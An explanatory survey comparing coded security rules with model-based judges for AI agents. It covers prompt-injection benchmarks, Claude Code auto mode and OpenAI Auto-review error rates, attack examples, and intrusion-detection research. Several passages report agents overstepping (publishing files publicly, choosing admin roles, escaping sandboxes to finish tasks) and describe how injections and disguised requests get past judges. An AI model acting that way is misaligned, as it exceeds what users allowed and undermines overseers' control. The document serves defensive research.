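*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how well a model can write checks with automatic feedback. It has 300 tasks based on known security flaws. In each, the model received the vulnerable code and the fix, and had 50 minutes to write a static-analysis checker, a program that searches source code for that kind of flaw without running the code.

On average across seven models and three agent programs, 78% of the checkers compiled, and 74% reported the flaw in the old code but not in the fixed code. Only 32% passed every requirement, including a limit on false alarms in the wider codebase and a model's assessment of whether the checker captured the actual flaw. The best combination of model and agent program reached 45%. The share of usable checkers was higher than 32%, because a run also failed if its working process scored badly or it ran out of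 time. For one model, ignoring those two requirements raised the pass rate from 40% to 49%.

The fact that a rule compiles and works on the original example is therefore weak evidence that it is right. In one failure, the model's plan was to follow the possible paths through a program, but it wrote a simple pattern match that ignored the conditions that made the code safe. A model asked to prevent a repeat of the office's February fraud could make the same kind of mistake with a rule that matches that invoice's wording. The rule would block the February invoice and allow a corrected copy, but still miss the next fraud.

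Testing the checker during the work helped a lot. When He and colleagues hid the results of compiling and running it, one model's pass rate fell from 40% to 13%. It fell to 8% when they removed the reference material on how to write checkers. They ran these comparisons under somewhat different conditions from the original, so the lack of test results or reference material may not explain the whole drop.

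### Rules drafted for each request

A fixed policy has to allow everything the agent might legitimately do, but rules drafted for one request can be much stricter. For example, if a manager asks the agent to find a free afternoon next week, the agent doesn't need permission to pay anyone.

In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a model write such rules before the agent reads any outside data. The model lists the tools the task should need, in order, and what each tool's arguments should contain. For "book a flight from Paris to London", the rules would reject a booking from London to New York, even though it uses the expected tool.

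Agents often discover partway through a task that they need another step. The system allows extra steps that only read data. If an extra step would change something or contact someone, a second model, the *validator*, allows it only if it fits the user's original request. Otherwise the system asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests. Before the agent stores a tool result, a third model, the *isolator*, removes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

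Li and colleagues measured each part's effect on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Drafted rules | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Drafted rules and validator | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Drafted rules, validator and isolator | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
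| Isolator alone | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

The drafted rules stopped most attacks, but completion of harmless tasks fell by 20 points. Most of that drop came from tasks with three or more steps, where success under the fixed rules fell sharply. The validator restored about three-quarters of the lost completions but let some attacks through again.

On its own, the isolator lowered attack success by 21.7 percentage points, but by only 4.1 points when added to the rules and the validator. An office that already had the isolator could cut attack success from 8.96% to 1.35% by adding the other two parts, but would complete about four percentage points less of its harmless work.

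The 1.35% is also an average over four kinds of work. In banking, the kind closest to paying invoices, 4.86% of attacks succeeded. That rate rose to 7.64% when Li and colleagues wrote attacks aimed at the isolator.

More recent tests suggest that how much DRIFT reduces completion of harmless tasks depends mainly on the kind of task. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of DRIFT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On AgentDojo, DRIFT cut attack success from 49.0% to 3.7%, and completion of harmless tasks fell only from 89.7% to 86.6%. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, DRIFT cut attack success from 33.0% to 2.1%, but completion fell from 73.3% to 28.3%. A better agent doesn't help much if the plan written at the start excludes steps that turn out to be necessary.

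Rules based on the request also offer little protection when the request itself is harmful. In one set of coding tests, malicious users succeeded 95.0% of the time without DRIFT and 90.9% with it.

*NOMOS* compares its own fixed rules, which a model compiled once from a written policy, with those of Progent, a system in which a model drafts rules for each task. Both used the same model and the same AgentDojo banking tasks. Attack success was 46.5% without protection, 5.6% with Progent and 0% with the fixed rules. Agents completed 79.2% of harmless tasks without protection, 62.5% with Progent and 70.8% with the fixed rules, though with only 16 tasks, the difference between Progent and the fixed rules could be due to chance.

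Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent were in tasks that involved paying a bill, including the one with "bill-december-2023.txt" mentioned at the start. The user's request doesn't contain the account number, so a model working only from the request can't write a rule that requires the right one. The fixed policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, which blocks the attacker's account however the user words the request. It also blocks the genuine December bill, because that account number appears only in the file.

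This comparison comes from NOMOS itself, and Progent reports better results for its own system, with 1.0% attack success across AgentDojo and a loss of about three points on harmless tasks. Still, the bill example shows what a request can leave out. The office could combine the two approaches by keeping a reviewed rule about accounts and letting the model draft only additional restrictions for each task.

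That would also limit reliance on unreviewed rules. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model drafted rules for each task, and researchers compared them with the task by hand. This is reasonable in an experiment, but the accountant would spend longer checking a new policy before every payment than checking the payment itself.

### Rules learned from earlier verdicts

Rules can also come from a judge's past decisions. In AgentTrust, the system that Yang compared with coded rules, the judge may block an action because of a recognisable dangerous pattern. The system can then add that pattern to its coded rules, which block it the next time without calling the judge.

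Yang simulated this with 30 streams of 1,500 actions each. The share of actions sent to the judge fell from 50% to 44%, which cut judge calls by about one-eighth. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 84% to 85%, so the new rules mainly saved computation. Yang expects larger savings in ordinary use, where fewer actions would need a judge, which is plausible but untested. The simulation also reused stored verdicts instead of running the judge again.

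Most of the judge's work couldn't become rules this way, because many of its verdicts depend on context. When Yang reused the verdict from the most similar earlier action, it was right only about 58% of the time, close to guessing. The judge did better when it read similar cases as precedents before reaching its own verdict, but only if the precedents were reliable. With its own past verdicts as precedents, its accuracy on context-dependent actions rose just two points, to 72%, and fell in one category because the judge repeated old mistakes.

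Yang then stored a verdict only if a second judge agreed with it. This excluded 38% of the verdicts, but the share of correct precedents rose from 70% to 97%, and the judge's accuracy rose to 84%. The same check seems worthwhile before turning a verdict into a coded rule, since a wrong rule would apply without any judge reconsidering the case.

Even a log of correct decisions may not determine the right rule. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) reports a test in which a model inferred access rules from a log of past decisions. In one run it recovered eight of nine rules exactly, but replaced the ninth with a broader one that fitted the log equally well. For example, if a manager has only approved payments to the print shop under $500, nobody can tell from the log whether $600 would have been acceptable, so someone has to ask the manager.

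Le and colleagues take learning from verdicts further. After each run, a judge reads everything the agent did. If the judge finds that the agent caused harm, a model writes a policy describing the warning signs and the right response. The system groups related policies under more general ones and adds the most relevant to the agent's instructions in later runs. These policies are mostly advice to the agent rather than rules in code, so a manipulated agent can ignore them.

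In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the advice cut attack success from 49.0% to 0.42% on AgentDojo and from 33.0% to 0.54% on AgentDyn, without reducing the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. A defence that had the same model check each action against a fixed safety specification left attack success at 12.6% on AgentDojo and reduced completion of harmless tasks from 89.7% to 73.2%. The learned policies had an advantage in this comparison because the system kept learning from earlier attacks in the same test set.

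The policies also come too late to prevent the first harm of a given kind, because the system starts with none and writes one only after the judge has found a harmful run. In the office, the first invoice of a new kind of fraud could still get paid.

The judge's mistakes can also become policies. Some harmless tasks include steps that look suspicious, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked some of these runs as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate work. On one set of harmless tasks, the score fell from 66.9% without learned policies to 64.7% with a fixed set learned from attacks, and to 63.1% when the system kept learning during the harmless tasks.

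But freezing the policies gives up some protection. When an attacker kept adapting, attack success was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with policies frozen after the first 100 cases, and 9.4% with continued learning. The office could let the system keep proposing policies and have someone approve each one before it takes effect, though Le and colleagues didn't test this.

### One lasting mistake or many new ones

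Suppose there is a 10% chance that a drafted rule has a hole that lets through every invoice with a swapped account number. This is close to the 11% of AutoCedar's policies that differed from the reference, although some of those differences may have made the policy too strict. Suppose also that a judge misses each such invoice with a 10% chance, independently of the others. If 20 of these invoices arrive, the expected number of thefts is two in both cases, but the risks are quite different:

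| | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft | 10% | 88% |
| Chance that all 20 succeed | 10% | almost zero |
| Expected thefts if nobody responds | 2 | 2 |
| Expected thefts if the office fixes the rule after the first theft | 0.1 | not applicable |

If one theft would be a disaster, the rule is much safer. If the office can absorb one theft but not 20, the rule is safer only if somebody notices the first and fixes the hole. The office can also respond to a judge's mistake by changing the judge's instructions, but it's harder to know whether the change will work on the next invoice. For example, Wahi's four rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions didn't make its scores match the reference scores more often.

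If a rule blocks the print shop's invoice, someone will probably complain within days, but if a rule lets a stolen payment through, the office may not notice until the real vendor asks where the money is. Offices are therefore likely to fix rules that are too strict faster than rules that are too loose, and they may loosen the strict ones too far. Replaying a set of known attacks after every change would reduce this risk.

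Rules written separately for each request lack much of the advantage of lasting rules. The model can make a new mistake each time, as a judge can, and fixing the rules for one request doesn't fix them for the next. They still have one advantage over a judge that reads the invoice, because the model writes them before it reads anything the attacker wrote. DRIFT loses part of that advantage when its validator relaxes the rules during the task, and the attack success rate rises as a result.

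## Evidence from deployed systems and official guidance

The experiments so far used cases that researchers had collected or invented. Coding agents provide evidence from developers' daily work on code and servers that matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the judges in their products. The most detailed figures are for *auto mode*, the setting in Claude Code that lets Anthropic's judge approve or block actions in the user's place.

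### What reaches the judge

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and Anthropic uses ordinary code for the first two. The first is a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add their own rules. The second lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review and undo those changes later. The judge decides the third tier, which is everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

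The judge has a fast stage and a slower one. The fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. The slower stage reasons before it decides. The judge is given more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as mass deletion of stored data or switching off logs. These rules are prose instructions to a model, so the judge can misapply them.

Users' own rules are often too broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were about as broad as the Python one. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the judge.

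Letting agents edit project files without the judge's review leaves a gap, because a project file can be a script that somebody runs later or a setting that controls a live service. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises an independent stress test, reports that 93 of the agents' state-changing actions (36.8%) were such edits, so the judge never received them. Agents often edited files because the command-line tool they expected was missing, so the share may be lower in ordinary work. A better judge wouldn't have caught any of the 93, because skipping review is a failure of complete mediation.

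### How often the judge is wrong

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions. The intervals in the table follow from the size of each set.

| Test set | Mistakes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send out confidential data | 5.7% missed | 4.4% to 7.3% |

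The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate for dangerous actions might be as low as one in eleven or as high as almost one in three. This interval assumes that the 52 are typical, but Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the judge may well miss a larger share of those.

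The miss rate on the invented attempts is lower, although many of them were disguised. One likely reason is that users seldom say anything that sounds like permission to send passwords to a stranger's server.

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. Without the second stage, the judge would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile unless a miss is roughly 800 times as bad as a false block, which it could easily be. A false block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent is told the reason and tries another way, whereas a missed action might delete a company's production database. However, 850 false blocks in 10,000 actions might lead users to turn the judge off.

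Auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This limits repeated attempts, but by the earlier formula, at least one of three independent attempts would still succeed 43% of the time at a 17% miss rate.

The number of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the judge prevents. Anthropic cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a refusal, as evidence that the judge is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if the judge reviewed 26 harmless actions per session.

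### Mistakes about consent

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the consent mistakes mentioned earlier. In one example, the user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as permission for the agent to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In another kind of miss, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the judge treated that as approval for the new one.

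The judge still needs the user's messages. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Consent would also be hard to enforce with ordinary code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) measures how many of the security rules that developers write in prose for coding agents match a control built into the agent. An automatic classifier found a match for 16.6% of rules overall and 6.9% of those about authorisation and approval. These figures are probably too high, because when people checked a sample, only about 35% of the classifier's matches held up. The classifier tended to count a match whenever a control could block the command, even if the control couldn't express the rest of the rule's condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what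 a file contains, and the built-in permission patterns don't inspect contents.

Code can avoid interpreting consent by requiring it in a fixed form. A rule could require the user to confirm every force-push by name, much as LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action. This seems better than a judge for a short list of rare, irreversible actions. It works less well for everything else, because each action added to the list brings back another confirmation prompt.

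Better information also helps the judge catch attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic never had access to, the updated judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Code can also look up whether a repository is public, so a rule against sending private code to public repositories could use the same fact without a model. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement such rules would have delivered.

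The same question applies to three incidents inside Anthropic that the company credits the judge with preventing. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

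A network limit would have stopped the publication, a cap on mass shutdowns could have stopped the second action, and denying the agent's account the power to grant administrative roles could have stopped the third. Code could therefore have prevented all three, but only if somebody had set up three separate limits in advance, whereas the judge covered them all with one set of instructions.

### What the judge replaces

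Before turning on auto mode, a user may have run the agent with no checks, read every request carefully, or approved requests out of habit. Compared with no checks, the judge is a large improvement because it stops about 83% of overstepping actions.

The comparison with careful review is harder because nobody has measured how many dangerous actions a careful reviewer stops. The 52 real cases can't be used to make this comparison, since some are in the set only because an employee refused them. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

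Habitual approval seems to be common. Users accepted 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its later ones. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to individual commands.

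The earlier experiment, in which most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command, is better evidence. Its published counts also show how far the testers' mistakes overlap with the judge's:

| | Judge blocked the command | Judge allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the judge would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the judge alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the judge's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. So the commands that got past the judge were also harder for people to catch. Having an inattentive manager review the commands the judge allows would add very little protection for the office.

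The testers also became less attentive as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The judge's rate did not change with session length. Real users probably start from a higher rate than the testers, but they may tire in the same way.

Anthropic also studied ordinary use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

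This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval when the work is risky. It also covers only sessions that the monitoring flagged. If the monitoring raises more false alarms about auto mode sessions, a smaller share of the flagged ones will involve harm even if auto mode prevents no harm. Self-selection also weakens Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, since keen users may both adopt it sooner and produce more.

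### A similar judge at OpenAI

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI had a second model review these requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, only the reviewer changes, and the limits on files and the network stay the same.

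Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the judge reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The judge therefore reduced the number of requests to the user from 720 to three.

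Code accounts for much of the human work saved here, because the sandbox let most actions run without any review. Anthropic similarly found that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%.

OpenAI's judge approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved requests from real work. It missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. It missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

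The two companies tested their judges on different cases, so these rates don't show which judge is better. Anthropic's miss rate was about three times as high on real cases as on synthetic ones, so OpenAI's 9.7% may also understate how much its judge would miss in practice.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the judge offers no guarantee. In tests, people and AI attackers misled it into approving commands. It also isn't meant to catch a model that hides a harmful plan, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the judge doesn't monitor.

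### Injected instructions and second chances

A very low miss rate can still be a problem if attackers can keep trying. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark by the testing firm Gray Swan. About 0.1% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% succeeded within 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

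If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate per attempt would give 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, after 100 attempts. The measured rate is lower, even though adapting should help the attacker. One possible explanation is that a few situations are easy to attack and the rest nearly impossible, so many of the 100 attempts have almost no chance of success. Rounding could also explain it, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.5% after 100 independent attempts. By the measured rates, an attacker with 100 attempts is about 50 times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one.

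Another test shows that a judge adds little when the agent already resists attacks. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode or other safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the safeguards could have stopped at most about one attack in 1,100. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 distinct scenarios, so even though none succeeded, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

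The difference was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% with Auto-review. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the judge may not account for all of the drop. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Judges can also do harm by blocking the wrong action. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relays a security researcher's observation that auto mode sometimes stopped the agent from shutting down harmful code that was already running.

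### Limits on what the agent can reach

In its account of containment, Anthropic recommends first limiting what an agent can reach, then using models to reduce what gets past those limits. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in the project, but blocks network access by default. Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen, and saved passwords stay outside it.

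Claude Code and Cowork differ partly because they have different users. A developer can usually read a shell command and judge whether it is safe, so Claude Code can prompt for approval. Most office workers can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgment. The manager who pays the print shop can't judge such commands either, so asking for approval would add no protection.

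Coded limits are most useful when the user has been fooled. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic's model-based defences compare actions with what the user asked for, and here the user had asked for the credentials to be sent. Blocking the outgoing connection or access to the credentials would have worked regardless of who gave the instruction.

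But a coded limit can also fail if it permits more than its author realised. Cowork may contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to function. An outside party reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on that service. The check allowed the upload because the address was approved. Similarly, a rule that lets the office agent contact the bank would allow every payment the bank's service offers, unless another rule restricts them.

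Anthropic fixed this with more precise code, adding a filter that passes requests to its service only if they carry the credentials of the user's own session. A judge might have detected some of these uploads, but the filter stops them all if it works as designed.

A check can also come too late. In three reported flaws, Claude Code processed settings or other input from a project before asking whether the user trusted it. An attacker could therefore put harmful instructions in a shared project and have them run before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask first.

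In these incidents, the standard isolation software held and the parts Anthropic had built around it failed. Widely used isolation software has survived years of attacks on many companies' systems, so it is a better candidate than a new filter for the simple, nearly perfect part in Littlewood and Rushby's analysis. These are a handful of incidents at one company, but they are a good reason not to assume that a check is reliable just because it is code.

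Isolation also has drawbacks. The virtual machine that confines Cowork blocks the monitoring software that many companies run on their computers, so security teams have to retrieve its records afterwards. Anthropic also reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

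### What official guidance recommends

The guidance from the SANS Institute and AWS, quoted at the start, recommends that a policy engine refuse any tool call that no rule permits. It also recommends that search systems return only records the user is already allowed to open, so that a manipulated agent never receives the rest, as Help Net Security reported in September 2026. High-impact actions should go to a person, however confident the model is. No single agent should combine access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content. The office agent has all three, because it reads the accounts, sends money and opens invoices from strangers.

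The statistics accompanying this advice measure how many organisations use AI and how much security breaches cost, not how well any of the controls work. Evidence for the policy engine and the restricted searches has to come from elsewhere, such as Anthropic's phishing exercise or the experiments with LeanGuard and Fides. The guidance also tells companies to record at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning their detection rules, but the statistics give no basis for choosing 30 days over 10.

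"The model is never the control" is also not an absolute rule. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse argues that fixed detection rules designed for human behaviour can't keep up with agents, and recommends monitoring that adapts to them. Under this advice, code still does the blocking, but learned methods can help detect problems. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises its response to a 2026 request from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that specialised agents might one day replace some coded limits if experience shows that the agents work better. AWS sells products for most of what it recommends. It says that its principles come from operating experience, but the summary gives no failure rates.

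AWS also proposes reducing human supervision of agents one type of task at a time, as their track record improves. The record would include what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened afterwards. Approval fatigue could make this record misleading. If reviewers approve 97% of requests without reading them, the agent and the human will appear to agree almost perfectly. The outcomes are therefore the most informative part of the record, but also the hardest to collect, because a fraudulent payment may go undetected for weeks. AWS recognises that too many requests make approval reflexive, and recommends that people review only actions with serious consequences. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports this advice.

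Governments have been more cautious about AI in systems that control machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers the computers that run equipment at facilities such as dams and water treatment plants. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they can invent plausible but false information.

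The principles allow some uses of learned components. Small predictive models that detect equipment faults are listed as one possible use, and language models are expected mainly in business systems further from the machinery. Before adding AI, operators should consider whether an established technology already meets the need, which is close to asking about the strongest deterministic substitute. They should set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, as in the Simplex architecture. They should also compare false alarms with the number of real faults, for the reasons Axelsson gave.

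This is sensible engineering advice, but CISA and its partners give no measured failure rates for AI in such plants. Their worked example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. The example sets a numerical target for downtime, a 25% reduction, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The principles are voluntary and don't specify how reliable a model would have to be before it could make a safety decision.

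ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), concerns *functional safety*, the engineering of systems that keep equipment safe, such as automatic shutdowns. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also notes that some existing standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems.

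TR 5469 discusses surrounding an AI system with a supervising function that keeps its behaviour within safe limits. It also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. That warning would apply to the security policies that Le and colleagues' system keeps rewriting. The report compares risks qualitatively, so engineers can use it to judge which of two arrangements is riskier, but not how often either will fail.

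TR 5469 offers guidance, not mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to set such requirements. The first part covers the same three uses of AI, including conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples of how to apply the requirements, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

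## Evidence from intrusion detection, vulnerability finding and patch review

Researchers were comparing learned security tools with simpler methods long before anyone built AI agents. How well a learned tool does seems to depend partly on whether code can check its answers. When an intrusion detector reports a break-in, an analyst has to work out whether one happened. When a system reports a software flaw, it can often prove the claim by making the software crash. A *patch*, or proposed fix, is in between, because tests can show that it is wrong but can't show that it is right.

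### Intrusion detection, where code can't settle the answer

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why few companies used learned intrusion detectors, when detectors based on hand-written signatures of known attacks were common. One reason they gave was that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but many of these detectors were meant to find new kinds of attack. Normal network traffic also varies so much that most unusual activity is harmless. Errors matter more than in book recommendation, where a wrong suggestion does little harm, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Researchers also had little realistic test data, so good laboratory results were weaker evidence of real-world performance than they appeared.

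Arp and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, later showed that such results can be misleading. They retested Kitsune, a detector that takes 115 measurements of each network packet and passes them through 13 small neural networks. The test data came from a simulated infection of household devices. As a baseline, they counted the packets in each 10-second window and flagged any count far outside the normal range. When both methods raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packets, the counting rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

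The rule did so well because the infection caused an obvious change in traffic volume. Normal activity even seemed to stop when the attack began. Arp and colleagues argue that this test gives no reason to prefer the neural network. They don't claim that counting packets would catch the same infection on a real network.

They found a similar problem with VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerable code. A much simpler classifier caught 96.3% of the vulnerable samples, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same false-positive rate. The simpler classifier was also learned, so this isn't evidence that deterministic code can replace learning, but it does suggest that VulDeePecker wasn't using its extra complexity to understand programs. Certain buffer sizes appeared almost only in the harmless samples, and VulDeePecker seems to have relied on such clues.

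Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with newer detectors in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. These detectors analyse records of which programs started which processes and which files they used. The baseline was an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or file path didn't appear in the training data. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a detector finds most of the attack processes and most of its alarms are correct.

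| Dataset | Allowlist | Best of four learned detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The allowlist did best on all four, but its scores were very poor. On FiveDirections, only 0.3% of the processes it flagged belonged to an attack. It would also miss an attacker who used only programs already on the machine, and Guerra and colleagues don't recommend it as a defence. On Cadets, a learned detector called Velox might be more useful in practice. About 88% of its alarms were correct, compared with 43% for the allowlist, and one correct alarm can be enough to start an investigation. The comparison shows only that these learned detectors' results did not justify their complexity on most of the datasets.

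Sommer and Paxson's worry about closed tests still applies. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained detectors on traffic from one network and tested them on another. At one stage, a detector with an F1 score of 0.997 on its own network missed 96.6% of the attacks on the other, probably because it had learned details of the first network's equipment. Removing more of the suspicious measurements cut the misses to 12.9%, but Atif and Ali chose which ones to remove by using results from the second network that a company installing a detector wouldn't have.

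### A language model that reads the alerts

Unlike older detectors, current language models can read an alert together with its context and explain what probably happened. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company with 200 employees, about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack. Canale mainly measured the share of attacks that a system found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day, since analysts can read only a limited number.

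By this measure, coded rules tuned to the company found 52% of the attacks. Two learned anomaly detectors found 3% and 4%. The best results came from a formula that combines weak signals about the same person or machine:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the new signal)

Suppose an employee logs in from an unfamiliar device, a signal with weight 0.4, and then reads an unusual amount of data, a signal with weight 0.5. The risk rises from 0 to 0.4 and then to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is high enough to raise an alert. Signals from frequently triggered rules get less weight, and the risk halves every six hours. This formula found 63% of the attacks when applied to signals from the tuned rules and from simple profiles of normal behaviour. Passing some of the risk to linked people and machines raised the figure to 71%.

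Canale then had language models review the alerts and close those that seemed harmless. One model removed 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed between 31% and 44% of the attacks it reviewed, so no analyst would have seen them. Attackers could increase that share by writing innocent explanations into fields they controlled. After reinforcement learning with known answers, a small model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of the alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36% before the training.

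The results were much better when code limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to the analysts, and the model could close the others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. With Gemini 4, the whole system kept 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, but 80% of the detected attacks would have reached an analyst whatever the model decided. The model closed none of the 25 attacks it reviewed, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12%. In three new simulations, it closed four attacks.

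These figures are also close to the best case, because every simulated system kept complete logs. The detection system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale hadn't used for tuning. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for using a model to save analysts time, within limits set by code, than for using one to detect attacks.

### Finding a flaw and checking it

Anyone can check a suspected software flaw by running the program again, whereas a company can't easily replay a suspicious login to find out whether a thief was behind it. The usual way to search for flaws is *fuzzing*, in which ordinary code feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that cause a crash or another clear error.

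If a proposed input costs *g* to produce and *c* to check, and a share *q* of proposals turn out to be real, the expected cost of one confirmed flaw is

(*g* + *c*) / *q*

Suppose each proposal from a model costs 50 cents, a test run costs one cent, and one proposal in 100 causes a crash. Each confirmed flaw costs $51, and no developer has to read the other 99 proposals. If a person had to spend half an hour checking each proposal instead, confirming one flaw would take 50 hours. A model that is nearly always wrong can therefore be very useful, but it can become nearly useless if people have to check its proposals instead of code.

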